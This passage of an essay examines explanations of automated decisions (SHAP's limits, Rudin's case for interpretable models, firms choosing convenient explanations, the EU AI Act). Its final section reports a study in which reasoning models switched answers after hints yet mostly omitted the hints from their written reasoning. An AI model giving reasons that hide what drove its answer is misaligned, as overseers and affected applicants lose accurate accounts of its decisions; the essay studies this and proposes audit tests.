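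Shanklin and colleagues applied this thinking to a procedure that researchers at the US bank Wells Fargo had proposed for writing these notices. The procedure groups related inputs into factors that an applicant can understand, uses Shapley's rule to compare her with an approved applicant, and reports the largest contributions. Grouping solves the problem in our example, because "missed payments" as a single factor gets 60 points and comes first. But the bank chooses the groups, so a lender that preferred to cite debt could keep every kind of missed payment separate and combine several kinds of debt. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the legal setting justifies some of the choices made in the procedure and leaves others open.

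### When a correct number suggests a false conclusion

An applicant who reads that debt took 14 points off her score will probably conclude that paying some of it off would raise her score, but SHAP does not guarantee that it would.

Suppose one lender deducts 2 points for every £1,000 of debt above £8,000, so an applicant who owes £15,000 loses 14 points. Another lender's model has learned from its data to deduct 18 points at £14,000 but only 14 at £15,000. If SHAP compares this applicant with someone who owes £8,000, it gives the debt a value of −14 under both models. Yet paying off £1,000 would raise the applicant's score by 2 points with the first lender and lower it by 4 with the second.

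Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that this weakness is general. Their theorem covers methods, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients, whose contributions add up to the difference between the model's output and a baseline output, and which treat an input on its own when it doesn't interact with others. If the model can be moderately complicated, as neural networks are, nobody can rely on these contributions to do better than guessing at whether raising an input would raise or lower the output. A contribution of zero also doesn't show that the model ignores the input, though one group of researchers had used Shapley values near zero to conclude that certain entry criteria for clinical trials had no effect on the result.

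The theorem concerns the worst case, and SHAP will often get the direction of an effect right. It works perfectly for the first lender. A lender can also rule out bumps like the second lender's by constraining the model, as Equifax does, so that more debt never improves a score. But Bilodeau and colleagues also found failures on eight standard datasets. Their simple remedy is to decide what you want to know and run the model on the changed input. A bank that wants to tell the applicant what £1,000 less debt would have done to the score can enter £14,000 and read the new one. The EU's Court of Justice suggested a similar explanation in the Dun & Bradstreet case, and it is one of the few that a company can give with complete accuracy for a black box.

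A ranking of a model's inputs by importance cannot always be faithful, stable and complete at once. Suppose two models are equally accurate, but one relies more on income and the other more on rent, which closely tracks income. A faithful ranking puts income first for one model and rent first for the other, while a stable ranking is the same for both. A complete ranking cannot leave the two inputs tied, so it cannot be both faithful and stable. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a general proof, checked in Lean, a language for computer-verified mathematics.

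A lender only has to explain the model it used, so the law doesn't require explanations to stay the same when the model is retrained. A bank that retrains its model every month might tell an applicant in March that her income was too low and in April that her rent was too high, even though nothing about her had changed. Both explanations could be accurate for the model used at the time, but she would have good reason to think the bank was making them up.

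### Should high-stakes decisions use interpretable models?

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin would avoid most of these problems by not using black boxes. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, starts from the premise that accuracy and interpretability need not conflict. Her main example is COMPAS, which uses more than 130 items of information. A learning algorithm called CORELS produced a model that predicts an arrest within two years if a defendant:

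- is a man aged 18 to 20
- is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences
- has more than three prior offences

The short model predicts no arrest for everyone else. On the Florida data, it was about as accurate as COMPAS and had similar rates of each kind of error. This is good evidence for replacing COMPAS, but it does not make the short model fair, because similar errors would bring back the dispute between ProPublica and Northpointe.

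Rudin also argues that being able to read a model helps people improve it. On a project to predict failures in New York's electricity grid, the choice of algorithm changed performance by at most 1 per cent. Understanding the results and correcting the data led to much larger gains.

Rudin's next premise is that explanations of black boxes must sometimes be wrong. If an explanation matched the model everywhere, she writes, people could use the explanation instead of the model. An explanation that matches 90 per cent of the time is wrong in the other 10 per cent, and nobody knows which cases those are. An explanation can also predict a model's outputs well but give the wrong reasons for them. Criminal records are correlated with race in American data, so a simple model that imitates a risk score might give "because they are black" as the reason for a high-risk rating when the score never used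 race. Rudin accuses ProPublica of making this mistake with its statistical model of COMPAS. ProPublica's comparison of error rates did not depend on that model.

This premise holds for explanations that imitate the whole model, but not for every explanation. For example, the bank can run the model to check whether the statement "With £5,000 less debt, the model would have approved you" is true. That statement can be perfectly accurate without describing the rest of the model.

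Rudin would reply that a true statement can leave out too much. She shows two nearly identical heat maps for one photograph of a dog, the first explaining why it might be a Siberian husky and the second why it might be a flute. She also objects that the smallest change in a counterfactual may not be the one that matters to a particular person, who knows things about their life that are not in the database.

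Rudin adds two practical objections. A judge who has information that the model does not use, such as how brutal a crime was, cannot tell how to combine it with a secret score. COMPAS, for example, leaves out the seriousness of the current crime, and Rudin suspects that many judges are unaware of this. Complicated models also make clerical errors more likely. If staff have a 1 per cent chance of entering each of 130 answers wrongly, about 73 per cent of the forms will contain at least one mistake. These are strong objections to COMPAS, but the first is about secrecy and the second is about the number of questions, so a company could address both by publishing a black box that used ten inputs.

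Rudin therefore proposes that nobody should deploy a black box for certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable model performs equally well. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) restates this and puts the burden of proof on the organisation that wants the black box. Proving that no good interpretable model exists would be very hard, so the proposal comes close to a ban. Rudin's weaker alternative, requiring organisations to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task, would be much easier to enforce. I see no good argument against it for loans and criminal risk, where the data come in tables and simple models do well.

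#### Images and language

Rudin's argument is harder to apply to data made of pixels or words, because a single pixel means nothing by itself. She accepts that deep learning brought major gains in computer vision, but argues that designers can build some interpretability into an image model without losing accuracy, for instance by having it compare a new picture with known cases. A doctor could then see which earlier scans the model matched to a new one, but would still have to work out how they are similar.

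For language, the best evidence comes from the company Guide Labs. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) trained Steerling-8B, a model with eight billion parameters. Just before its output, the model has a layer that represents the text as a sum of concepts from a library of more than 33,000 that people can name. Because the layer only adds the concepts together, each one's contribution to a chosen word can be calculated exactly. The company reports average benchmark results within about 10 per cent of those of similar-sized models that had used 2 to 16 times as much computing power. The loss in performance from making the models interpretable did not grow as they got larger.

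This weakens the claim that language models have to be opaque, but only the model's last step is interpretable. A conventional network still decides which concepts are present, and a separate channel carries information that the library's concepts don't cover. If the model refused a loan because of the concept "financial instability", the applicant could learn that this concept was decisive, but she would need a further attribution to the input words to find out which sentence in her application triggered it. Madsen and colleagues also trained the model to make that attribution more reliable. Some chatbots are still much more capable than this model, so Rudin's condition of equal performance is not yet met for general language tasks.

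### Validation instead of explanation in medicine

Some writers on medicine think the demand for explanation is a mistake. In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London argued in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* that doctors often use treatments they cannot explain because they have evidence that the treatments work, as they did with aspirin for decades. London thought that insisting on explainable systems could harm patients if those systems were less accurate.

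Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam reached a similar conclusion in 2021, based on the weakness of the explanations. In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care*, they pointed out that a heat map may show which part of a chest X-ray influenced a model without showing whether the model responded to a sign of disease there or to something irrelevant. Doctors tend to assume that the model responded to the same feature they would have. The researchers recommended thorough testing on different groups of patients in preference to explanations of individual results.

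The pneumonia project is the best answer to them. The usual validation would have missed the asthma fault, which researchers found because one of the models was readable. But this example supports interpretable models much more than it supports heat maps.

Explanation can also show why a validated system fails somewhere else. Rudin describes a network for reading X-rays that had learned to use the word "portable", which was printed on images from one type of machine. Testing at a second hospital could reveal a drop in accuracy, but an explanation could help identify the cause. London and Ghassemi's group are right to put performance first when approving a medical system, as long as the tests cover the decisions the system will influence. But good average performance doesn't help a patient who wants to dispute her own diagnosis.

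### The company chooses the explanation

A developer looking for a bug and a doctor using a diagnostic tool want the most informative explanation available, but a bank that has refused a loan may not. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, call the first situation cooperative and the second adversarial. The refused applicant might use the explanation to accuse the bank of discrimination, so the bank, which usually decides which explanation she gets, benefits from choosing one she can't use against it.

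Bordt and colleagues found that it has plenty to choose from, without having to lie:

- It can choose the method. Four well-known methods gave markedly different accounts of the same prediction about one person's income.
- It can choose which counterfactual to send. In a common set of German credit data, each applicant had more than 100.
- It can choose the model. Two models of diabetes agreed on 94 per cent of their predictions, but the explanations could differ even where the predictions were the same.
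- It can choose the comparison group. In a small artificial example, comparing a person with her own group instead of with everybody moved almost all the credit from one input to another.

Researchers have also shown that companies could deliberately make explanations misleading. But the ordinary choices involved in producing an explanation are more troubling for a regulator, because each has a respectable technical justification. For example, a company might honestly choose to compare an applicant with other women, and her sex may then disappear from the list of reasons.

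Bordt and colleagues conclude that an outside examiner should ignore the company's explanations. The examiner has to be able to run the model even to check whether an explanation fits it, and anyone who can run the model can test directly whether it treats women or immigrants worse. This argument is convincing for finding discrimination, and ProPublica's work on COMPAS is an example of such testing.

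It works less well for the applicant. She cannot run the model, and she would not learn from a finding that the bank treats women fairly on average that it had confused her with someone else. Regulators could reduce the bank's freedom by fixing the method, the comparison group and the number of reasons in advance. A bank could then no longer look for the most convenient answer after the applicant had complained. The method would still have limits, but they would be the same for every lender, and an examiner could rerun a sample of explanations to see whether the bank had followed the rule. Regulation B's commentary fixes these choices only in part, since it gives two acceptable comparison groups and permits other methods.

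### Scoring the methods against the AI Act

In a study from April 2026, Sovrano and colleagues tried to work out which explanation methods suit which duties in the EU's AI Act. They first read the Act for the properties each duty seems to require, and sorted these into three categories. Faithfulness means naming the inputs that mattered and leaving out those that did not. Robustness means that similar cases get similar explanations, even if someone tries to interfere. Complexity covers how short or detailed the explanation should be. They then rated ten methods from 1 to 5 on each property. They used ChatGPT to draft the ratings from the literature, then changed every one.

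For each article, a method's score is the average of its results in the categories that the article requires, with less weight on properties that the Act only partly requires. Articles 13 and 14 require nothing about complexity, so only the other two categories count for them. The study leaves out methods that do the wrong job, such as those that describe the model in general when the duty is to explain one decision. Article 86, the right to an explanation, requires all three, so SHAP's score for it is

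(1.00 for faithfulness + 0.80 for robustness + 0.60 for brevity) / 3 = 0.80

| Duty | What the explanation should be like | Highest scores |
|---|---|---|
| Article 86: explain a decision to the person affected | Faithful, stable and short | SHAP 0.80, Anchors 0.68, RuleSHAP 0.67 |
| Articles 13 and 14: let users interpret and oversee the system | Faithful, robust and reasonably complete | SHAP 0.84, RuleSHAP 0.70, partial dependence plots 0.65 |
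| Article 11: document the system before use | Faithful, robust, complete and detailed | SHAP 0.76, RuleSHAP 0.73, partial dependence plots 0.70 |

Anchors finds a short rule that is nearly always enough to produce the model's answer, such as "debt above £14,000 and income below £42,000". RuleSHAP uses SHAP to build a set of rules that approximates the model. A partial dependence plot shows how the average prediction changes with one input.

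The ranking is less certain than its precise scores make it seem. Sovrano and colleagues varied the legal weights by up to 0.2 without changing the order of the methods, but they did not vary the ratings or the equal weighting of the categories. If brevity counted twice as much as each other category, which seems reasonable for a letter to an ordinary borrower, Anchors would overtake SHAP for Article 86, by 0.76 to 0.75. On the study's own ratings, RuleSHAP and the counterfactual tool DiCE both score 0.67 for that article, while LIME scores 0.40.

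SHAP's perfect mark for faithfulness is also hard to reconcile with Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem. The mark is fair for dividing up a score, which SHAP does exactly, but SHAP would deserve a lower one as a guide to what the applicant should change. The researchers warn that high marks do not prove compliance. They also left out interpretable models used directly for decisions, whose explanations would be faithful by construction.

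### Does the Act require these methods at all?

In 2023 Cecilia Panigutti and colleagues argued in *The role of explainable AI in the context of the AI Act* that the proposed Act neither required XAI nor banned black boxes. They read its articles on transparency and human oversight as aiming at documentation, instructions and competent supervision, with XAI as one possible tool. Bordt and colleagues had read the draft much the same way.

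Both groups wrote before the European Parliament added the right to an explanation that became Article 86. Article 86 strengthens the case for giving reasons but doesn't require a particular technique. A bank with an additive model could explain a decision from the model's own calculation, and a bank with a black box could rerun the model with different data. Panigutti and colleagues' reading therefore still looks right for the final Act. But a company that uses a black box and can say nothing accurate about why it refused someone will struggle to give the "clear and meaningful" explanation that Article 86 requires, however good its documentation.

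Technical standards ought to make this more definite. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have been drafting one on record-keeping, transparency and human oversight. One difficulty is disagreement over terms. *Explainability in AI Policies* (Nannini, Balayn and Smith, 2023) reviewed policies in the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom and found that people who write AI standards had not agreed on what "explainability" and "interpretability" mean. Many policies relied on coarse ideas of what an explanation is, which gives companies a lot of discretion over the explanations they provide.

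A useful standard would have to require more than an explanation. It could make companies state what the explanation claims, name the baseline, and publish the results of a test that fits the claim. If a bank tells people in its letters what would have changed the result, the test is to make those changes and count how often the result changes. Any auditor with access to the model could run it.

### When a language model writes its own reasons

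Nothing in ordinary training guarantees that the reasons a language model gives describe what determined its answer. The same is true of the reasoning that many models write out before they answer, since both are outputs of the model. A model can therefore seem to meet a duty to explain, by giving reasons in plain words for anything it produces, without explaining its answer accurately. Madsen and colleagues mention this as one of the problems that led them to build an interpretable model instead.

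In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), researchers at Anthropic tested whether a model's written reasoning includes what influenced its answer. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured a particular answer. When the hint made a model switch to the hinted answer, they checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek R1 39 per cent. In the remaining cases, a reader would have seen an argument for the answer but no mention of the hint that prompted it.

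Newer models have replaced both of these, and the rates may be quite different now. They may also differ between a quiz and a loan application. The method of the experiment matters more for the law than the percentages, because a lender can use it on its own system. Suppose a language model reads loan applications and writes an explanation for each refusal. The lender can change only the postcode, run each version of the application many times, and compare the answers. If the postcode changes the decisions but the explanations never mention it, the lender has been sending people false reasons. Under US law, a notice that leaves out a principal reason is unlawful, whether a person or a model wrote it.

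The lender could also use the language model only to pull figures such as income and debt out of documents and to put the reasons in the letter into readable English. Staff or the applicant could check the figures, and an additive model would calculate the score. The reasons would then come from the additive model's arithmetic.
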